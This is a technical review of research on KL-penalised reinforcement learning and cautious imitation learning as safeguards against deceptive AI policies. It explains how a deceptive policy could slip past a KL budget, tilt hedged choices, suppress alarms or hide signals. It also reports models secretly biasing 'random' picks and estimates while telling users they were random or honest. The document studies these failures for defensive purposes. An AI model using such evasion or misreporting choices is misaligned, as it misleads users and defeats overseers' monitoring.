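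If the extra length is Δ bits, each twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so the data seen before then doesn't change that ratio. When E happens, the twins together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the mixture's posterior weight. This means the mixture gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the policy's total divergence from the mixture is at most Δ ln 2 nats.

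With Δ at 30 bits, the twins hold about a billionth of the weight or more, and the total penalty for switching to the near-optimal policy is at most 20.8 nats. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which would give 43 nats, but the steps of the proof support the lower figure.)

The bound is the same for an episode of ten steps or ten million, because the mixture updates on the agent's own actions. Suppose the near-optimal policy always takes one particular action at each step, and every hypothesis except the twins gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,024:

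| Action after E | Weight of the twins beforehand | Mixture's probability for the action | Penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | one in a billion | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| Second | one in a million | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| Third | one in a thousand | 0.2% | 6.24 |
| Fourth | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Fifth | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The penalties total 20.8 nats, and later actions add almost nothing. Over a million steps, the average is 0.00002 nats per step. An inspector who looked only at recent steps would see the agent match its base model almost perfectly.

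In the deviation argument, outcomes from an honest source shift weight away from a hypothesis that deviates. Here the agent supplies the data, so each deviation shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it. The agent also incurs no penalty while it copies the mixture, so it can wait for its opportunity and still have its full budget when E arrives.

Theorem 1 shows that a cap above Δ ln 2 cannot keep the agent from near-maximal reward once E occurs. It does not show whether a tighter cap could prevent this. It also does not prove that near-maximal reward is harmful, which depends on the reward and on what the agent can do.

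### How slowly simple new events run out

More human data makes the mixture a better imitator but barely tightens this constraint, because the number of recorded human actions doesn't appear in the bound. The bound changes only because, as the record grows, the simplest events have already happened and the remaining ones take longer to describe.

Proposition 2 in the same paper shows how slow this change is. Reaching step number T is always a new event, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing T. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. After a billion steps, a typical step number takes about 30 bits to write down, but "ten to the power of a hundred" has a shorter description, and that step is still to come. Cohen and colleagues use a known result about such numbers to show that the complexity of the simplest event still ahead grows more slowly than any computable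 function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

The proposition allows the new event to come at any later time, but no real system will run for 10^100 steps. Whether the result matters in practice depends on whether simple new events occur while a system is in use. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets. For a chatbot, the first conversation dated in a new year might be such an event.

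### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Solomonoff's prior is impossible to compute, so the paper also tests part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model plays a student in a conversation, and a reinforcement-learning agent plays the teacher. A separate program rates how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. An episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the base model for the KL penalty.

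The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is usual in industry, but could not find a workable setting. A small penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then built an agent whose total divergence over an episode could not exceed a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

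The agents drifted towards empty replies. When the teacher wrote nothing, the student tended to write nothing back, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish this silence, and continuing the silence then used little more. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode and again used the budget essentially only once. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to change the spacing, and it established the silence less reliably.

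GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals are between about two and five percentage points either way, so none of these results is close.

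A penalty of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of the people who wrote the training data than from the base model's imitation of them. The researchers also retrained the agents on episodes twice as long with the same total budgets, which halved the average penalty per token. The agents gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. The researchers advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the average.

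According to the paper, the experiment does not confirm the theorem, because the base model and the training were both too weak. In theory, high-reward policies are simple because a short program can search for them. The agent's silence is also a simple policy, but not because it earns a high reward, so the experiment did not test this step. It does support the claim that an agent can, with only a small penalty, redirect a base model towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Here, that behaviour made the agent a worse teacher but did not make it dangerous.

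That was in 2024, and no direct replication seems to have followed. Later work has found a similar pattern on other tasks. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Their predictions differ mainly over the opening tokens of a response, and the differences stay small once both continue from the same opening. Forcing the model from before reinforcement learning to begin with a suitable opening recovers most of the gain in accuracy. The penalty for a new style of reasoning falls largely at the start, as the penalty for silence did, although developers wanted this change.

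### Where a language model is uncertain

How much room a real model leaves for a deceptive policy depends on how often the model hedges its predictions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B produced while working through competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so the next token was almost certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, roughly that of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The most uncertain tokens were often words that begin a new step in the reasoning, such as "however", "thus" and "suppose". The most certain ones tended to complete a word, a formula or a piece of code.

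By this measure, a 10,000-token response contains about 2,000 uncertain tokens. If each were an even choice between two options, a policy with a budget of 20.8 nats could fully determine 30 of them, changing 15 on average. If it instead spread the budget evenly over all 2,000, it could shift the probabilities at each token by about seven percentage points and change about 144 tokens.

Such changes matter only if the options lead to different results, as they often do in mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the model Qwen2.5-32B before and after two kinds of reinforcement learning that reward correct answers. The forecast stayed almost the same at over 98% of positions with the first kind and over 83% with the second. The researchers then had the original model write responses, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two forecasts differed enough. With the first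 kind of training, changing about 38 tokens per response, less than 4% of the total, raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from about 8% to over 25%, as high as the trained model's. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices brought accuracy back down to about 8%.

Most of the replacement tokens looked reasonable, and human readers would often have found the two options interchangeable, but the choice still changed what the model wrote next. Where the two models' predictions differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the untrained model's top three over 80% of the time, and over 90% of the time in the more conservative version.

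To estimate the penalty roughly, suppose each of the 38 changes came from a choice between two equally likely options, and the trained model always picked the same one. Half of such choices would have come out that way anyway, so 38 changes imply about 76 choices. At about 0.69 nats each, the total is about 53 nats. That is under three times the larger budget in the silent-teacher experiment, and accuracy rose threefold. The paper doesn't report this total, and the real choices were not all even, so the true figure could be quite different.

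Several other groups have found the same concentration:

- *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training changed the preferred token at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. The new choice was on average about the untrained model's second, and entropy at these positions was 5 to 12 times as high as elsewhere.
- *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recovers 90.5% of the gain in accuracy by using the trained model's token at about 4% of positions.
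- In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), replacing about 4% of tokens at well-chosen positions worked better than replacing 25% at random. With a different pair of models, it took about 20% of tokens to recover some 91% of the gap.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the strongest link to uncertainty. The more uncertain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change in log-probability, and the most uncertain 5% accounted for about half. This is partly because the measure tracks the token that was most likely under the untrained model. If that token's probability is already near 100%, it can hardly rise, so only a sharp fall would register.

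Wang and colleagues went further and trained on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 63.5% on one year's competition problems with this method, against 55.8% when trained on every token. The 8-billion-parameter version did about equally well either way. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. None of this training used a KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why the gains came from uncertain tokens.

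### Disputes about the uncertain tokens

*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result on mathematics text, but found that it failed when models had to reason about images. There, training on the most uncertain 20% of tokens gave an average score of 56.5, below the 57.1 from training on all of them. Many of the tokens that depended most on the image had low entropy, because the image made them easy to predict. The most uncertain 20% included only 59% of the most image-dependent tokens. A policy that misreported an image would therefore often have to do so where the honest forecast is confident and deviating from it incurs a large loss penalty.

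Even in mathematics, training can change confident predictions as well as uncertain ones. In *Sparse but Critical*, the more conservative training method mostly affected uncertain predictions, but the less constrained one also overrode confident ones.

Papers also disagree about what the uncertain tokens do. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly routine terms such as "sqrt" and formatting marks. Words that signalled a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", were more common among the tokens that the model had given the lowest probability. By contrast, *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) again finds connectives such as "since" and "therefore" among the high-entropy tokens.

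In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) offer a way to separate these cases by splitting each prediction into three parts: whether the next token will be a connective or formatting mark, which one it will be if so, and which substantive word it will be if not. A model may split its probability almost evenly between "so" and "thus" but put almost all of it on one number for the token that follows. In models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of tokens. In the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, they made up at most 3%.

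Some of the uncertainty is therefore about wording, but wording can still affect content. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured up to 0.81 nats of information between a connective and the first substantive word after it, so a policy could influence what comes next by choosing its connective. Counting high-entropy tokens gives an upper estimate of how many useful choices a policy has. The swapping experiments are better evidence that some of those choices matter.

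These experiments rewarded correct answers, and the changes they found were improvements. They show how much can depend on a few choices among plausible tokens, but they do not show a policy using those choices for a hidden purpose.

### Asking a model to choose at random

When a user asks for a random number from 1 to 30, the honest forecast is even by definition. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probabilities that open-weight models give to each answer. Of the models tested, 15 had usable versions from before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. All 15 chose less evenly after tuning. Ansari also reports how far each distribution's entropy falls below the maximum, which is the same as the distribution penalty measured against an even choice:

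| Model | Penalty before tuning (nats) | Penalty after tuning (nats) | Favourite number after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.06 | 0.21 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.03 | 0.81 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.53 | 14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.05 | 3.40 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma model gives 17 a probability of 99.96%, although it had no preference for that number before tuning. This leaves practically no randomness, whereas the maximum entropy is ln 30, or 3.40 nats. Unlike the untuned models, the tuned ones also avoid round numbers. The 15 models have at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

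How much room a later policy has therefore depends on which version is the base model. Always answering 8 adds 3.4 nats per answer when measured against an even forecast, but at least 7.8 nats when measured against the tuned Gemma model, because all the numbers other than 17 have a combined probability of 0.04% under that model.

Models showed similar habits in other tests. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a tuned model asked for random choices gave heads in 85% of coin flips, 7 in 97% of picks from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of picks from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 about half the time. Results also vary with the language and the kind of number requested. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-k2.5 chose integers between −10 and 10 nearly evenly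 in English but always gave the same answer in Chinese. Most models in that paper produced four-digit PINs almost evenly.

A bias toward 17 serves no obvious aim, but in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied choices whose results a model might care about. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, to settle a group's plans by picking one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. Most of the other models also showed a bias, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not when they reasoned the longest.

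Access to outside randomness helped only when it left little room for interpretation. A tool that gave the exact time reduced GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.53. The model often decided how to read the time after seeing it, although it could have used the last digit as a coin flip. A coin-flip tool, with its obvious rule of heads for the first option, reduced the correlation to 0.14. Whatever the method, the models mostly told users that the pick was random.

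Estimates can move in the same way when the true value is very uncertain. Betley and colleagues asked models for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the answer exceeded a threshold. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows its estimate falling from 54 million to 36 million while the model repeatedly said it was being honest. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer on this question.

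These results are the closest in this literature to a policy biasing hedged choices towards what it prefers. They do not show a deceptive policy, because the experiments measure a bias and whether the model discloses it, but not its cause. The activity ratings also correlate strongly with the models' views of what would be good for the user, so some choices may have been attempts to help. Users would be misled in either case. A single biased pick would look like any other random pick, and measuring the correlation took 10,000 pairings.

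### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

Theorem 1 assumes that an imitator stays uncertain in situations its data did not cover, but real networks can be confident in them. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots that learn from expert demonstrations and then improve by trial and error, with a KL penalty for departing from an imitation of the expert. The imitator was a neural network that predicted the mean and spread of a bell curve for each movement. The researchers trained it by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss.

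Near the demonstrations, the predicted spread reflected the real variation in the expert's movements. Elsewhere it shrank almost to zero, when it should have grown. Training fits the spread to the available data, so it doesn't teach the network to predict high uncertainty where there is no data.

The penalty grows sharply as the imitator's standard deviation shrinks. Suppose the agent's movements have a standard deviation of 0.1, and their mean differs from the imitator's by 0.2. The divergence is 2 nats if the imitator's standard deviation is also 0.1, but 247 nats if it has shrunk to 0.01. In unfamiliar situations, the penalty therefore pulls the agent strongly towards movements the imitator has no evidence for. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable, and that setting a minimum standard deviation did not adequately fix the problem.

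An overconfident base model leaves a deceptive policy less room to act without a penalty than a hedged one does. But the tighter penalty protects people only if the confident prediction is safe, and an imitator's guess far from its training data may be neither safe nor what the expert would do. It is unclear whether large language models are more likely to fail through hedging or through overconfidence. In the silent teacher setting, Mixtral left room for unusual behaviour, while the tuned models in Ansari's tests were almost certain where they should have been undecided.

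Correcting the overconfidence brings back the original problem. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose predicted spread grows with distance from the data, and the robots learned much better. The wider spread helped because it let the agent depart from the imitator in unfamiliar situations, the same situations in which, by Theorem 1, a near-optimal policy can switch. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic base model that withholds probability where credible hypotheses disagree.

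## Acting only where credible hypotheses agree

The pessimistic base model builds on the imitator in Cohen and colleagues' *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks the human demonstrator to choose wherever credible hypotheses disagree. As long as the honest hypothesis stays credible, a deceptive one can't cause an action on its own, however much posterior weight it has. It can still shift the odds between two actions that the demonstrator might well take, but only partway toward the odds it assigns.

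### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator considers a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action after any history. It starts with a prior weight for each hypothesis and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At every step it follows the same procedure:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps a *top set*. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number.
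2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives, and takes the action itself with that probability.
3. If the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose five hypotheses have weights of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and α is 0.1. The 15% hypothesis is in the top set because it has 16% of the combined weight of itself and the hypotheses ranked above it, which is more than α. The 4% hypothesis is not in the set because its share, calculated the same way, is only 4%. The top set can never have more than 1/α members.

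Cohen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a simulated human travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 possible agents. A client quits if the record of recommendations fits some other set of probabilities over 100 times better than the true set. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients want a restaurant in three steps out of eight, so the agent handled about 4% of the recommendations.

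The imitator is very cautious in this example. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading hypothesis assigned a 22% probability to one particular recommendation for the second client, while others in the top set assigned it between 11% and 44%. The imitator used the lowest figure, 11%, although a hypothesis that assigned it had only about one four-millionth of the leader's weight.

### What the theorems guarantee

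All the main theorems assume realizability, which here means the demonstrator's true policy is among the hypotheses. Let w be that policy's prior weight, A the number of possible actions, and S = A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

- **Theorem 1:** The expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most S, so requests for help become rare.
- **Theorem 2:** The true policy stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w.
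- **Theorem 3:** If it does stay, the imitator's own action probabilities approach the demonstrator's. The expected sum of the cubed errors is at most S/(1 − α/w), where the error at each step is the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities.
- **Theorem 4:** Under the same condition, the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator over the first t steps is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).
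- **Theorem 5:** Suppose a bad event would have probability b if the demonstrator acted for all t steps. Let p be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set. Then p × exp(−(t²S/p)^(1/3)) is at most b. The paper solves this for p, and the resulting bound shrinks roughly as t²S/(ln 1/b)³ when b is tiny.

Theorems 3 and 4 also require α to be smaller than w. Theorems 4 and 5 require the environment and the demonstrator to behave the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action.

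The short proof of Theorem 2 uses the reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight. When the demonstrator acts, this quantity never rises on average, because the actions follow the true policy's probabilities. It starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. While it stays below 1/α, the true policy is in the top set.

In the travel example, if all the hypotheses start with equal weight, Theorem 2 puts the chance of ever losing the true policy at no more than five in a billion. The other bounds are far too loose to help. S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum in Theorem 1 can't exceed 32,768 over the whole run. Theorem 5 gives a limit below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it. The simulation suggests that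 the imitator does much better than its bounds.

### What triggers a request for help

A mixture's even forecast can reflect either chance or disagreement between hypotheses, and the imitator treats these cases differently. If every hypothesis in the top set assigns 0.5 to each of "left" and "right", the lowest probability for each action is 0.5. These sum to 1, so the imitator picks at random and never asks. If one hypothesis assigns probability 1 to "left" and another assigns probability 1 to "right", both of the lowest probabilities are zero, and the imitator always asks. With two hypotheses, the probability of asking, θ, is the total variation distance between them, and the entropy of the forecast has no separate effect on it.

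The imitator therefore acts alone when the demonstrator's choice is random, and asks the demonstrator when the hedge comes from ignorance that one observation could resolve. When the hedge comes from a hard computation, the imitator acts if no credible hypothesis can do the calculation, but asks if one can and gives a more confident forecast.

Asking the demonstrator does not help for long if its answers come from a long calculation that only the deceptive hypothesis can do. Suppose the honest hypothesis always assigns 50% to "yes", while the deceptive one assigns 90% when the answer is yes and hedges at 50% otherwise. They disagree only when the answer is yes, and the imitator then asks with a probability of 0.4. Each time it asks, the odds of the deceptive hypothesis against the honest one rise by a factor of 1.8. If the two start at even odds and α is 10⁻¹⁴, the honest hypothesis drops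 out of the top set after about 55 requests. Theorem 2 does not rule this out because it assumes realizability, and neither hypothesis is the demonstrator's true policy.

### How much of a tilt gets through

If the demonstrator never takes an action and the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives that action is zero, however likely the other policies make it. Asking the demonstrator doesn't change this, because the demonstrator won't choose the action either.

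A tilt between two plausible actions is harder to block. Suppose the demonstrator takes each action with probability 0.5, but one credible hypothesis assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability assigned to it, here 0.5 and 0.4, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.1. The demonstrator then picks each action half the time, which adds 0.05 to each. The overall probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so half the tilt remains.

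In a Bayesian mixture, a hypothesis with 1% of the weight and a tilt of 0.1 moves the forecast by only 0.001. Here the same hypothesis moves the odds by 0.05, because every member of the top set can lower a probability equally, whatever its weight. But several hypotheses that tilt the same way have no more effect than the one with the largest tilt. If one assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another assigns 0.4 and 0.6, their effects on the odds cancel, and the imitator queries twice as often as it would with either one alone.

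There is a general limit on how far any hypothesis can push. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability d and the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability for that action is at most d. Asking the demonstrator adds θ × d. The total is therefore at most

(1 + θ) × d.

The tilt above reaches this limit exactly, since 1.1 × 0.5 is 0.55. Because θ can't exceed 1, no action can become more than twice as likely as under the demonstrator.

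These factors multiply over a sequence of steps, and the product can become large. Suppose a demonstrator watching a machine has a 1% chance of raising an alarm at each step. A deceptive hypothesis agrees with the true policy on everything except the alarm, which it gives a probability of zero. The imitator then asks the demonstrator 1% of the time, and the demonstrator raises the alarm in 1% of those cases, so the chance of an alarm is one in 10,000 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the factor of 1.01 per step compounds to about 21,000, raising the chance of no alarm from about one in 23,000 to 90%.

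In this example, the first alarm the demonstrator raises on request eliminates the deceptive hypothesis, but by then the hypothesis will have suppressed 99 other alarms on average. The imitator is built to avoid doing things the demonstrator wouldn't do, and is less reliable at doing everything the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some events might happen only with the demonstrator in control.

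### The cost of a tilt when only requests count

The imitator learns nothing about the demonstrator from actions it takes alone, so a hypothesis can lose weight only when the imitator asks the demonstrator. At an even choice, a hypothesis that tilts the probabilities by δ triggers a request with probability δ. When the demonstrator answers, that hypothesis loses about 2δ² nats on average, by the quadratic rule for small shifts, so its expected loss per step is about 2δ³. For a tilt of 0.1, this is 0.002 nats, a tenth of the expected loss if the demonstrator answered at every step.

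Theorem 1 has a cube for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues first show that the squared disagreement among credible hypotheses has a finite expected sum over the steps the imitator observes. The imitator observes each step with probability θ, which is the third factor.

The loss budget now depends on α. If a deceptive and an honest hypothesis start at even odds, the deceptive one can keep lowering probabilities until the odds against it reach about 1/α. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, it can lose 32.2 nats, compared with the 6.9 nats assumed in earlier examples. This is enough for about 15,800 tilts of 0.1, which alter about 790 choices. Lowering α makes the true policy less likely to drop out of the top set, but also keeps deceptive hypotheses in it for longer.

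A hypothesis alters more choices when it spreads smaller tilts over more of them. The table shows what a hypothesis can do with 32.2 nats, compared with a system that follows the deceptive hypothesis alone but scores it on every choice.

| Number of even choices | Tilt at each | Expected requests for help | Choices altered | Choices altered if every choice is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 1,160 | 580 | 400 |
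| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 25,300 | 12,600 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0025 | 2.5 million | 1.3 million | 127,000 |

The imitator halves each small tilt but still lets more of them through than full scoring does, because it rarely sees what the demonstrator would have done. The share of choices affected still falls towards zero. Operators could also notice signs of the tilts, since the imitator asks for help about twice for every choice they alter. Thousands of requests about a choice between two equally good couriers would give operators reason to investigate.

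Cohen's remark in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* about salvaging something by tilting came from a step-by-step account of what a deceptive model would do under this design. The model first checks whether α is low enough to keep an honest model in the top set permanently. If it is, any false prediction will immediately trigger a request, so the deceptive model can only tilt, or wait in case the operators lose patience and raise α.

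### Objections to the design

In the discussion, Christiano objected mainly to the number of requests. He described a case with N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N potentially catastrophic decisions. At each decision, one bad hypothesis predicts something other than the right answer, except at one unknown decision where all the bad ones predict the same catastrophic answer. The imitator can't tell that decision from the others, so it has to make a request every time. The number of requests then grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w could be smaller than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

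Cohen agreed that the worst case was at least this bad, and that the bound in the paper was worse. But he thought the case was unrealistic for early learning. Most wrong hypotheses fail at once on ordinary data, so each observation might eliminate half of them, and the number of requests would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, it would depend on how much more weight deceptive hypotheses have than the true one. The paper similarly suggests letting the demonstrator choose every action for an initial period, so that the true policy has more weight when the imitator takes over. Christiano replied that the number of requests would still be unworkable if deceptive hypotheses outweigh the true one by the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ that he feared.

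They also disagreed about whether deceptive hypotheses would spread out their deviations to use up the demonstrator's time. Cohen thought they wouldn't, because each would deviate at the best moment for its own purposes, and wearing down the operators would mainly benefit the others. If many deviated together, a single request could eliminate them all. Christiano argued that competent hypotheses would avoid moments when a request was nearly certain. If operators would tolerate only a billion requests and there were a billion such hypotheses, the operators should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen answered that the imitator doesn't have to guess the moments in advance, because each deviation triggers the request. He also preferred to limit the long-run share of steps that need a request, rather than the total number of requests.

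Hypotheses that tilt can alter more choices by taking turns, but not dramatically more. If 1,000 of them start with the same weight and take turns at even choices, each has its own loss budget but only a thousandth of the steps. Together they can alter about ten times as many choices as one could alone.

Another commenter imagined 10¹⁰ equally weighted policies, all but one of which behave well until the demonstrator is distracted and then take the same action to kill the demonstrator. If α is 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 policies and probably leaves out the true one, so the imitator takes the lethal action. Every later request to the demonstrator then returns no action, and the imitator learns to do nothing. If α is 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes all the policies, so the imitator asks the demonstrator instead. Safety therefore depends heavily on setting α below w, but the designers can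 only estimate w, and the paper gives no general method for choosing such an α.

A small α can greatly increase the computation the imitator needs, because it must get a forecast from every member of the top set, which can have up to 1/α members. Christiano expected this to multiply the computation at every step. Kosoy hoped that an efficient algorithm could consider several plausible hypotheses without running them all, since a malign hypothesis must do something similar to identify what it is attacking. Christiano also asked whether waiting for help is always safe, since many such systems might stop at the same time.

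The lack of a workable approximation is the most serious practical problem. The obvious substitute for the top set is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained separately. One commenter worried that such networks would share the same errors, and another pointed to evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly. If every member makes the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the imitator doesn't defer to the demonstrator. Cohen accepted this, and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. The paper cites some encouraging evidence from a simpler setting, a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator was more robust when it deferred to the demonstrator if an ensemble disagreed. That experiment did not test deceptive members, and its environment could restart after a failure.

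### The imitator as a base model

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* proposes a base model for a reward-seeking agent that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the imitator's credible hypotheses. This would close the loophole that lets an agent switch to a near-optimal policy after a new event. In an ordinary mixture, the hypotheses that predict such a switch raise the probability of the dangerous actions, but they can't raise the minimum across hypotheses.

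The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the true policy is in the top set, the base model gives every action at most the demonstrator's probability. A lower base probability can only increase an agent's penalty, so

KL(agent‖base model) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator).

Any agent that stays within its budget relative to the base model therefore also stays within that budget relative to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, an agent that might take it has an infinite penalty. Using an ordinary imitator as the base model doesn't guarantee this.

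The drawback is that even an honest agent can build up a large penalty by acting. In the example with lowest probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, an agent that always acts incurs a penalty of at least ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, per step. A lifetime limit of 20.8 nats would allow at most 197 such steps, even if the agent never tried to steer. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and ideally it would then ask the demonstrator.

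The proposal removes the freedom an agent gets from the base model's ignorance, but not the freedom it gets from the demonstrator's own randomness. Even if the base model were a perfect copy of the demonstrator, an agent could use its budget to steer choices between equally likely actions. A hypothesis in the top set can also influence what the agent chooses by making the penalty for one plausible action larger than for another, as the tilted hypothesis does here by lowering a probability from 0.5 to 0.4.

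Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no tractable way to approximate the imitator, so they could not test the proposal. They thought ensembles might be a step towards one, but were reluctant to endorse them where a catastrophe was possible, unless there was a strong argument that the ensemble covered all the relevant hypotheses. They also expected the constraint to limit performance, perhaps to a level only moderately better than human.

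### Related methods since 2024

No direct approximation of the imitator seems to have appeared since. The closest method is in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* by Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025). They combine several existing models, s of which are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round, their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it declines to answer.

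With s and R both set to 1, the algorithm produces each answer with the lowest probability that any model gives it. The imitator does the same, but asks where this algorithm declines. In general, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. The algorithm never updates the models' weights, so a deceptive model doesn't lose influence over time.

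The algorithm blocks unusual answers much better than it removes a bias toward one option. Suppose two honest models assign two options probabilities of 50/50 and a third assigns 60/40, with s set to 2. The favoured option then makes up 52.6% of the answers the algorithm gives, compared with 53.3% under a plain average of the three models.

Kalai and colleagues also limit hidden signals. Each response can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits about a secret beyond what the safe models would reveal, which is one bit when R is 1, but the total can grow over repeated prompts. They tested this with an image generator and 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in images that looked normal. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It declined 37% of the time with one round and never with four. The test was easy because the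 two ordinary sources were identical and the third gave probability 1 to its own images and zero to everything else.

Separately trained language models may agree far less. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between two safe models can shrink exponentially with the length of the text, so the algorithm would almost always decline. An imitator that worked one token at a time would face a similar problem. If its credible hypotheses disagreed by 5% at each token, it would ask for help about 25 times in a 500-token reply. One idea from Kalai and colleagues is to train large models to stay close to a small, trusted one so that they overlap more.

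*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant meant to withstand collusion between models. If fewer than half of the models are unsafe, its safety condition limits the group's risk to the number of models times the average risk of the safe ones, plus a negligible amount. The variant must also keep some chance of eventually giving an answer, even a risky one.

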